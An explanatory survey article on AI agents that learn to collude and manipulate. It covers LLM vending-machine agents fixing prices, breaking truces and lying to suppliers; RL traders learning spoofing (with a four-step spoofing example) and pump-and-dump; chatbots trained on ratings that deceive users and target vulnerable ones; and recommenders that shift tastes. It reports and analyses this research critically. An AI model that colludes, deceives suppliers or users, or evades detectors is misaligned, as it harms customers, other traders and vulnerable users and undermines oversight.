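In a February game described by the fan site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its good suppliers secret.

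An early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less often than its predecessors but still fixed prices and took part in market allocation, in which competitors agree who will sell what. In one game, it accepted a rival's offer and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened price wars. In one email, it told a competitor that the competitor would "bleed out first", and offered to hold its own prices if the competitor restored theirs. This was an explicit proposal for a reward-punishment scheme, which researchers have to infer from behaviour when they study Q-learners.

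Opus 4.8 then played five games against GPT-5.5 and a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Fable 5 made every proposal to fix prices, and that Opus 4.8 accepted such offers but GPT-5.5 never did. Five games reveal little about how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs also ran 24 other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

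Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as large as Opus 4.8's.

In July, Claude Opus 5 played six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It proposed or joined a price cartel in every game, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each agent knew that its rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they all used human names.

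GPT-5.6 Sol also organised a cartel. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which all the agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

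A seller can earn more by undercutting the others, but only until they respond. Suppose three sellers each sell ten bottles a day at $2.15, making 65 cents a bottle, or $6.50 a day. If one of them cuts its price to $2.14 and takes all 30 sales, it makes $19.20 a day. In the simulation, Opus 5 soon matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote to the management to demand a penalty for Opus 5.

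Across all the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) reports, for example, that Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 their pact would last all year, secretly broke it after 12 days, and admitted this a week later. In another game, Opus 5 emailed a proposal to end the price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

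The number of broken truces measures bad faith towards rivals, but it is a poor measure of harm to customers, who usually gain when a seller abandons a price agreement.

It isn't clear that this scheming earned the models more money. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182, which several news reports linked to its misconduct, was its average in the single-player test. In the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to the news aggregator TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. Fable 5 had also finished behind both of its rivals in June.

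### Agents that recognised the law and went ahead

Several models wrote that price-fixing was illegal or risky and then did it. When a rival offered Opus 4.8 a price agreement, it considered in its reasoning whether this was "something I'd get reported for". It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that "tacit price coordination" broke no rule, and sent a message accepting the offer. Calling the agreement "tacit" made it easier to justify, but the term was wrong because sellers who agree on prices by message are colluding explicitly.

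On another occasion, Opus 4.8 turned down a similar plan as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that rejected collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more".

Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and at first refused on ethical grounds. It later suggested that the sellers divide up the product lines instead, reasoning that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement, although dividing a market is a standard form of cartel.

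Knowing the law was clearly not enough to stop these agents, but it is harder to say why they went ahead. Andon Labs thinks that training rewards models for bad behaviour, but that they also avoid seeing themselves as bad and so look for excuses. The quoted reasoning fits this explanation, but an agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what caused its actions. Another possible explanation is that an early refusal drops out of the text the agents can still see, because a game is so long that they have to condense their own records along the way. The published examples are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

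Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the conduct than on how much harm it would do, but one refusal is weak evidence for this.

The word "collusion" fits these agreements in its ordinary sense, as it did in Anthropic's own pricing game. The agents exchanged messages, agreed on prices and charged them, at least for a while. Whether the law would find an agreement between the companies using such agents is a separate question.

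### False quotes and free stock

By September, the models no longer formed cartels, but they still lied. Andon Labs ran four arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, a model from SpaceX's AI division. It also ran each model alone six times. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

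Opus 5.5 met that standard several times. In one solo run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied a list of real prices by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

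Grok 4.7 used a similar trick when a wholesaler's price was $2.55. It asked the wholesaler to match $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45. Its notes also included a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not been charged for.

These false quotes are manipulation in the sense used for human traders, because the agent gains by distorting what a supplier believes. The instructions did not ask for them, but the test encourages them by rewarding tough negotiation and having no supplier check a customer's claims. These examples came from solo runs, so agents can invent prices without competing against other models.

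During a game, an agent can write down that a bluff worked and try it again, but its initial readiness to bluff came from earlier training.

### Why the September agents did not collude

Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a split this complete would occur less than once in 200 times if the two models were equally likely to collude in any given game. But four games are too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes. A model that formed cartels in a third of its games would get through four without one about 20 per cent of the time.

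Training is a plausible reason why Opus 5.5 rejected collusion. The model considered colluding and decided against it about thirty times, so it did not overlook the option. Anthropic had also known for months that this test produced cartels, because its published reports on its models included Andon Labs' findings. But training has not brought steady improvement. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, while the later Fable 5 and Opus 5 colluded more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but the later GPT-6 Sol was less honest with them.

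The mix of rivals could matter just as much. All three competitors changed between July and September, and a cartel needs at least one agent to propose it and another to accept. Opus 4.8 accepted offers in June but made none, so it might have shown no sign of collusion in a market of agents like itself. Opus 5 refused at first but gave in later. Opus 5.5 may have found it easier to keep refusing if its new rivals never pressed it to collude.

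*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) suggests how much one partner can matter, although the evidence is indirect because the task was not a pricing game. It studied pairs of language model agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had come to approve it without checking. Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent still approved unchecked work. As long as the reward favoured approval, collusion formed again around that agent, even when the new partner was a different model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time.

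Andon Labs could test the effect of rivals by replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in the July line-up. Without that test, training is the most likely part of the explanation, given the thirty refusals, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### From the simulation to real businesses

The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". These agents might not behave this way in a real business, just as a person who robs a bank in a video game isn't likely to rob a real one. But an Andon Labs co-founder, in Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, doubted that models can tell simulation from reality reliably enough for the comparison to be reassuring. An agent that recognises a test could also behave better than it would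 in a real shop, which would make a clean result like September's less informative.

The arena also had no working enforcement. In the July games, every report to management received an automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon". Management never intervened, even though GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly reported Opus 5 for offering wholesale discounts to rivals that kept to agreed retail prices. Real businesses face customers who complain, suppliers who share information and authorities that can impose fines. Opus 4.8 considered whether someone might report it, which suggests that real penalties would change some of this behaviour, but there were none in these games.

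Reports in 2026 also described AI agents coordinating outside simulations without anyone having planned it. Andon Labs has moved on to real trade with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Agents in that contest can no longer excuse lying or agreeing on prices by saying that the customers don't exist.

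## Trading agents that learned to manipulate prices

The vending machine agents misled suppliers by writing to them. A trading program on a stock exchange can't message its rivals, but it can mislead them with its orders, which they see and use to guess where the price is going. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a simulation in which an agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof. It placed buy orders that pushed the price up, sold its shares and cancelled the orders. Nobody told it to do this, but Byrd had given it every action it needed, so it is unclear how much the agent worked out for itself.

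### How spoofing works

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A trader can use a limit order to add an offer at a chosen price, or a market order to trade immediately at the best price on the list. If the highest offer to buy a share is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, a trader who places a market order to buy one share pays $100.01.

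Traders watch the balance between buy and sell offers in the order book. If there are offers to buy 800 shares at the best price and offers to sell 200, the imbalance is (800 − 200) ÷ (800 + 200), or 0.6. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) calls a book buy-heavy when the imbalance is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about once every two seconds when the book was buy-heavy, and about once every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. Traders seem to take an excess of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise, and hurry to buy before it does.

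A spoofer creates the pile. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares could do it like this:

1. Post a limit order to sell 100 shares at $100.01.
2. Post a limit order to buy 2,000 shares at $99.99, with no wish to buy any.
3. Wait for other traders to see the apparent demand and start buying, which fills the small sell order.
4. Cancel the large buy order.

A sell order for Cisco shares at the best price had a 10 per cent chance of filling within five seconds when the order book was balanced, and an 18 per cent chance when buy orders outweighed sell orders. The spoofer risks having the large order filled before cancelling it.

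The large order doesn't have to be at the best price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) models how an order's size and its distance from the best price affect what happens next on cryptocurrency exchanges, and estimates that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market. Many of those orders were presumably genuine, so the estimate measures how often spoofing was possible.

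### An agent that found spoofing profitable

Byrd's simulated market has 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 place fairly random orders around their private valuations of the share, and another 500 buy or sell when the market price differs from their valuations. The last ten are fast traders that predict short-term price movements from the order book, so they are the ones a spoofer can mislead.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it for 1,160 simulated days, 200 of them with the spoofing switched off. Byrd then used the records from these runs to train a neural network to detect spoofing. The detector examines 20 consecutive orders and cancellations from one trader and gives them a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means they look like spoofing. Its only inputs are whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or the selling side.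 It misclassified 37 of roughly 520,000 test sequences.

Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with a Q-learner. Its reward was the profit or loss in dollars each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every request it sent to the exchange. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target, and whether the market had moved since it placed an unfilled order. It had six actions:

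- buy a fixed number of shares immediately
- post an order to buy at slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares immediately
- cancel all unfilled orders
- cancel unfilled orders and post a new one near the current price
- do nothing

A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing. Two other versions had all six actions but received guidance from the detector during training. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this process ten times.

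| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily result of an order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to three actions | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| All six actions, no guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| All six, detector adjusts choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| All six, detector adjusts rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, which Byrd reports separately and which usually did better than the others.

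The unguided agent's profit and detector score are not quite comparable, because the profit comes from runs with waiting buy orders of 2,500 shares, while the score is an average over six order sizes. Profit peaked at about $121,000 a day with orders of 1,500 shares, so the table understates how much could be earned by spoofing.

The ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, but the agent's profit was less than 1 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, who don't read the order book and presumably took the other side of many of the order-book traders' bad trades. A regulator who judged the damage by the agent's profit would therefore miss most of it.

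The spoofing agent also occasionally suffered enormous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted the orders it was using as bait.

### What the agent had to work out

To spoof, the agent had to learn to post buy orders while it already owned shares, wait for the price to rise, sell, and then cancel the orders. None of the six actions is spoofing by itself, since honest traders also routinely post and cancel orders, and nothing in the reward favoured misleading anyone.

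But the agent had only a few actions to search, and Byrd already knew they were enough to spoof profitably. Before training the agent, Byrd wrote two fixed rules that used the same actions and the same yes-or-no facts. The spoofing rule earned $48,627 a day and the honest rule earned $517. The fifth action was especially useful for spoofing, because a spoofer has to keep moving its bait orders so that they stay near the current price without being accepted. Byrd also chose the size of the orders and supplied ten traders who reliably reacted to them.

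The agent discovered how to combine the moves, but the designer supplied the moves and a market where combining them was profitable. For a trading firm, this still counts as a discovery, because any useful trading program needs to be able to post and cancel orders. It is less clear that the agent would have found spoofing if it had hundreds of possible actions to choose from, or if it faced traders who learn to ignore suspicious orders.

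The comparison with the restricted agent is also weaker than it looks, because that agent couldn't post waiting orders at all, let alone cancel them. Its low profit doesn't show how much an agent could earn by posting orders and leaving them there.

An earlier simulation built in much more. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their trader a manipulative version of every purchase and sale, and specified in advance how manipulation would help when nobody wanted to trade. They then calculated the best plan from a complete description of the small simulated market, instead of letting an agent find it by trial and error. From one starting position, the trader reached its target in two steps with manipulation and in four with honest trading.

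That calculation can show when manipulation is profitable, but not whether an agent would discover it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might not have been optimal if they had set up the model differently. Their results on deterrence are more useful. When they raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Lowering the chance that manipulation would succeed worked less well. Even at one in ten, manipulation was still among the best actions in some situations.

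Cartea and colleagues did not list manipulation among the trader's actions and built more of it into the market. Their trader is a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. It can post a small or a large limit order on either side, trade one share immediately, or do nothing. They count it as spoofing when the trader posts a large order on one side and then an order on the other side in the next period.

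The large order cancels itself after one period, so the trader never has to decide to withdraw it. In the basic model, the order also always tilts the order book. Given these assumptions, Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is the best policy for some range of attitudes to risk, as long as limit orders fill more easily on the side that a tilted book favours. The proof applies to any algorithm that finds the best policy, so they didn't need to train a particular program.

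The conditions held for all six Nasdaq stocks in the study, whether the trader acted every five seconds, every second or twice a second. The assumption that large orders always tilt the book is less secure. For most of the stocks, the highest failure rate at which the result still holds is between 20 and 50 per cent, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, it is between 4 and 20 per cent.

The firm controls the trader's aversion to risk by setting a penalty for holding shares. With a high penalty, the trader avoids spoofing because somebody might accept the large order and leave it holding the shares. It spoofs more often when the penalty is lower. A manager who lowered the penalty would probably see this as a decision about risk, without realising that it could also make the program manipulate the market.

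Cartea and colleagues also found cases where the trader wants its large order to fill. Suppose it posts a large buy order and buys a share that way. The book is now buy-heavy, so the trader can quickly resell the share at a higher price and keep the difference. In their example with Amazon shares, the large order was worth posting only when the trader preferred it to fill.

It is debatable whether this is spoofing. A later version of the work, in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), uses "spoofing" only for cases in which the trader would rather the large order did not fill, and calls the wider category quote-based manipulation. The distinction is sensible for laws that depend on an intention to cancel, but it makes little difference to the other traders, who see the same misleading order either way.

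### Training with a spoofing detector

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to keep the agent from spoofing. The simpler one multiplies the reward for closing a profitable position by 1 minus the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. If the score is 0.8, a $1,000 profit counts as only $200 in training, though the agent still keeps the full $1,000.

The other method adjusts the agent's choices directly. Before each move, the program adds every possible action to the agent's recent history and asks what the detector's score would be. It then multiplies the estimated value of each action by 1 minus that score. The chance of choosing action a is

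P(a) = e^(Q(a) × (1 − score(a))) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions

Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions with estimated values of 4 and 2. Without guidance, it picks the first 88 per cent of the time. If the first action would result in a detector score of 0.75 and the second a score of zero, guidance lowers the first action's value from 4 to 1, and the agent picks it only 27 per cent of the time.

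Both methods cut the detector's score by about 90 per cent or more and eliminated the agent's catastrophic losses. The guided agents earned about a third as much as the unguided agent in the table, and less than a fifth of the best unguided result, but still around 50 times as much as the restricted agent. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

That conclusion depends heavily on the detector, which learned to recognize spoofing from Byrd's own handwritten program. A low score shows only that an agent doesn't behave like that program. The agent may still be misleading other traders, as the order-book traders' losses suggest. They lost about $84,000 a day each alongside the guided agents, compared with less than $2,000 alongside the restricted one. Some of that could come from legitimate competition, but it is a lot for ten traders to lose to an agent that isn't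 distorting what they see.

Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises. An agent trained to lower its score could learn a new form of spoofing that the detector does not recognise. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman had already trained a spoofing program to avoid detection by making its orders look like ordinary market making. Their program was explicitly trained to evade detection, whereas an agent trained like Byrd's could learn to do so because it raises the agent's reward.

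A fairer test would judge the guided agents with a second detector that wasn't used in their training, or directly measure how much their unfilled orders changed other traders' behavior.

### Pushing the price up before selling

An agent can also manipulate a market with real trades. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys enough to set the price rising, waits for others to start buying, and sells to them at the higher price.

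In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) built very little into the trading program, which could only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 steps. Mizuta searched for profitable plans with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the most profitable ones, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. With 10,000 plans in each of 1,500 generations, the search required 15 million market simulations.

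The winning plan bought heavily near the start. Other traders followed the trend, so the price kept rising after the program slowed its buying, and the program sold to them at higher prices. Nobody had described a pump-and-dump to the program. But Mizuta's 900 ordinary traders were very easy to exploit this way, because each one combined its view of what the share was worth, the recent price trend and some random noise, and the maximum weight on the trend was 100 times the maximum on either of the others.

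The search also replayed the same market every time, with the same traders and the same random events, so the program found a good schedule for one day rather than a rule it could use on other days. Mizuta ran the full search only once, and argues correctly that one case is enough to show that such a discovery is possible. But one case doesn't show how often it would happen.

Mizuta also tested the program on a fixed record of past prices, as trading firms commonly do. Its purchases then had no effect on the price, and it bought shares when they were cheap. An agent can't learn to move prices if its trades don't affect the prices in its training data. A firm that switches to a more realistic simulator to get better results may therefore give its agent its first chance to learn manipulation.

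In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) replaced the other traders with a formula for how trades move the price. Their agent starts with no shares and must end with none after 21 periods. Apart from the effect of the agent's own trades, the price moves at random with no trend, so the agent can expect to profit only from that effect.

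In their model, each trade permanently changes the market price and also has a temporary cost, because a large trade gets a worse price than a small one. Suppose the price starts at 100, there are no random movements, and buying one unit raises the price permanently by 1. The temporary cost is 0.5 for each unit traded in a period, so someone who buys one unit pays 0.5 above the market price, and someone who sells two receives 1 below it for each unit. The agent buys one unit in each of four periods, then sells two units in each of two periods.

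| Step | Permanent effect proportional to volume | Permanent effect follows the square root of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 unit four times | Pays 100.5 + 101.5 + 102.5 + 103.5 = 408 | Pays 408 |
| Market price after buying | 104 | 104 |
| Sell 2 units | Receives 2 × 103 = 206 | Receives 206 |
| Market price after first sale | 102 | 102.59 |
| Sell 2 units | Receives 2 × 101 = 202 | Receives 2 × 101.59 = 203.17 |
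| Profit | 0 | 1.17 |

In the first case, selling two units lowers the price by exactly as much as buying two units one at a time raised it. With these numbers, any schedule that ends with no holdings breaks even. In the second case, selling two units together lowers the price by only 1.41, the square root of 2. The agent can therefore push the price up with several small purchases, then sell in larger blocks before the price returns to its starting level.

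Tsaknaki and colleagues used a more extreme version, in which doubling a trade increases its permanent effect by only 7 per cent. This formula allows profitable manipulation, and they tested whether an agent could find it without knowing the formula. The agent used a neural network to choose the size of each trade based on its holdings, the time and the current price. After 500 practice runs, it had learned to buy for 20 periods and sell everything in the last one.

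The agent's basic trading pattern required much less discovery than the title suggests. The reward in each period is the market price multiplied by the number of units bought, minus the temporary cost, so the agent earns an immediate reward for buying. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first and buy everything back at the end. The reward therefore strongly favored trading in one direction, and the rule that the agent must finish with no shares forced it to reverse those trades. The agent did learn to make smaller trades as training went on, and it made money in new simulations under some conditions.

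The researchers compared it with a more traditional method, which had the important advantage of starting with the correct formula. That method only had to estimate the formula's parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculate the best plan. The table gives the average profit of each in 1,000 new simulations, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. Volatility is the size of the random price movements.

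| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 practice runs | Estimated formula, 500 orders | Estimated formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 (could be chance) | −5,942 | −4,082 |

At the lowest volatility, the traditional method earned more than the learning agent when it had data from 5,000 orders. At the middle level, the learning agent earned more even with a tenth as much data. The formula raises trading volume to the power of 0.1, but the traditional method estimated that power as 0.79 from 500 orders and 0.48 from 5,000. Plans based on 500 orders lost money on average, and plans based on 5,000 earned very little. The agent avoided these errors because it didn't need to estimate the formula. Still, it earned only about a fifth of the available profit in these two markets, where a plan calculated with the true formula and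 parameters averaged 23 to 25.

At the highest volatility, neither method made a reliable profit. The learning agent made money on average, but the random price movements were so large that this could have been luck, and the traditional method lost heavily. This level is also the most realistic of the three, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The two levels at which the agent succeeded are less than a fifth as high. In a market as noisy as Microsoft's, an agent would probably need far more than 500 practice runs to learn that this kind of manipulation is profitable.

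## Models rewarded for approval that learned to manipulate people

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can gain by misleading them, just as a trading agent can gain by misleading other traders. Users can give a thumbs-up to a reply that isn't good for them. Developers still have good reasons to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are free to collect and show roughly what customers like.

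In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on user ratings. The chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage gambling, theft and drug use. When only a few users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to reserve it for those users. The main reason to be careful with the result is that other language models played all the users.

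### Training on ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Its earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all the situations they tested. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users.
2. A model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is an average weighted by how likely the model thinks each rating is. If it puts 60 per cent on an 8 and 40 per cent on a 5, the reward is 6.8.
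3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets | No mention of errors, which the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
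| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user takes the step, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained chatbot praised the plan and called it "a temporary loan". Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

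The researchers never told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and they instructed it to help the patient in therapy conversations. But they did specify what the simulated users would like. A vulnerable overspender, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking instructions also stated that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot only had to discover that hiding errors was rewarded.

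"Manipulation" fits the booking and advice settings best, because the chatbot won approval there by misleading people about their situation. Agreeing with someone's politics is closer to flattery. The therapy replies are in between, since those users already wanted encouragement and the chatbot supplied bad reasons for it.

### Singling out vulnerable users

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most simulated users preferred honest advice and only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes on each user, and these notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

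For example, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90 |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users earns the most reward, but it raises the average by only 0.12. A developer watching that average would see a chatbot that nearly everyone likes.

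The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. Half the users in the follow-up tests were vulnerable. In one test, the only sign of vulnerability was a preference for red over blue, and the chatbot learned to target these users faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which users were vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

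### Why the remedies and safety tests fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but this made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about completed bookings and started discouraging people from taking the trip instead. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy setting, the filter caught the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

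Standard safety tests barely detected the change. In one flattery test, the user asks a quiz question and offers a guess. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem or argument they claim to have written. A third test checks whether the model completes sentences offensively. None of them includes a dependent patient or a failed booking. Scores often stayed the same even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot looked no different from the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer could easily have concluded that the remedy had worked.

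Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. This is a big improvement, but such a test could still miss a chatbot that misbehaves only with a kind of user the test doesn't include.

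Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers asked it to write out its motives first, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, but only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Some of the reasoning contained explicit plans to exploit a user's dependence. As with the vending machine agents, though, the written reasoning may not show what caused the replies.

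### Recommenders that change what people like

A recommender system, which picks videos or articles for people, can have a similar incentive without saying anything. Suppose a recommender chooses two videos, one after the other, for a viewer who clicks on 60 per cent of the cooking videos it offers and 40 per cent of the conspiracy videos. Being offered one conspiracy video raises the viewer's click rate for the next conspiracy video to 90 per cent, while being offered a cooking video doesn't change either rate.

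| Videos offered | Expected clicks, first step | Expected clicks, second step | Total | Total judged by original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conspiracy, then conspiracy | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A short-sighted learner, which counts only the next click, offers cooking both times. A learner that counts both clicks equally offers conspiracy videos, because it loses 0.2 of a click now but gains 0.3 later. With a discount factor of δ, changing the viewer's tastes gives a higher discounted total of clicks if 0.4 + 0.9δ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6δ, that is, if δ is above two thirds.

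Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern with simulated users whose tastes changed over time. They scored each recommender on how much users valued its choices at the time, and on how much they would have valued those choices with their original tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Engagement by original tastes |
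|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The short-sighted one also moved them, but less, so short-sightedness is not a complete safeguard. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable, so moving users towards those tastes could increase engagement. Because original tastes are a crude standard, the researchers also compared the results with how tastes would have drifted under random recommendations. The far-sighted recommender did worst by that measure too.

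Short-sightedness can also fail because of how a developer trains the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used a simple game in which a selfish move gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. Always being selfish scores −0.5 a round, and never being selfish scores 0. A learner that maximizes only the current round's score should still be selfish, and with ordinary training it was.

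The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, a common way to tune a program. Learners that had earlier given up the quick gain now scored better, so they were more likely to be copied. The group often ended up acting as if future reward mattered, although nobody had changed the reward. Some Q-learners with a discount factor of zero did the same without any copying, because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, which makes cooperating look better than it is.

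Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that scored its recommender on how well it predicted clicks. Articles made readers more interested in their topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender could therefore score better by changing readers' interests or by driving away the less predictable readers. Both changes happened faster when training copied the best learners. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how strong those reactions are on a real news site.

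### Training for sales, votes and likes

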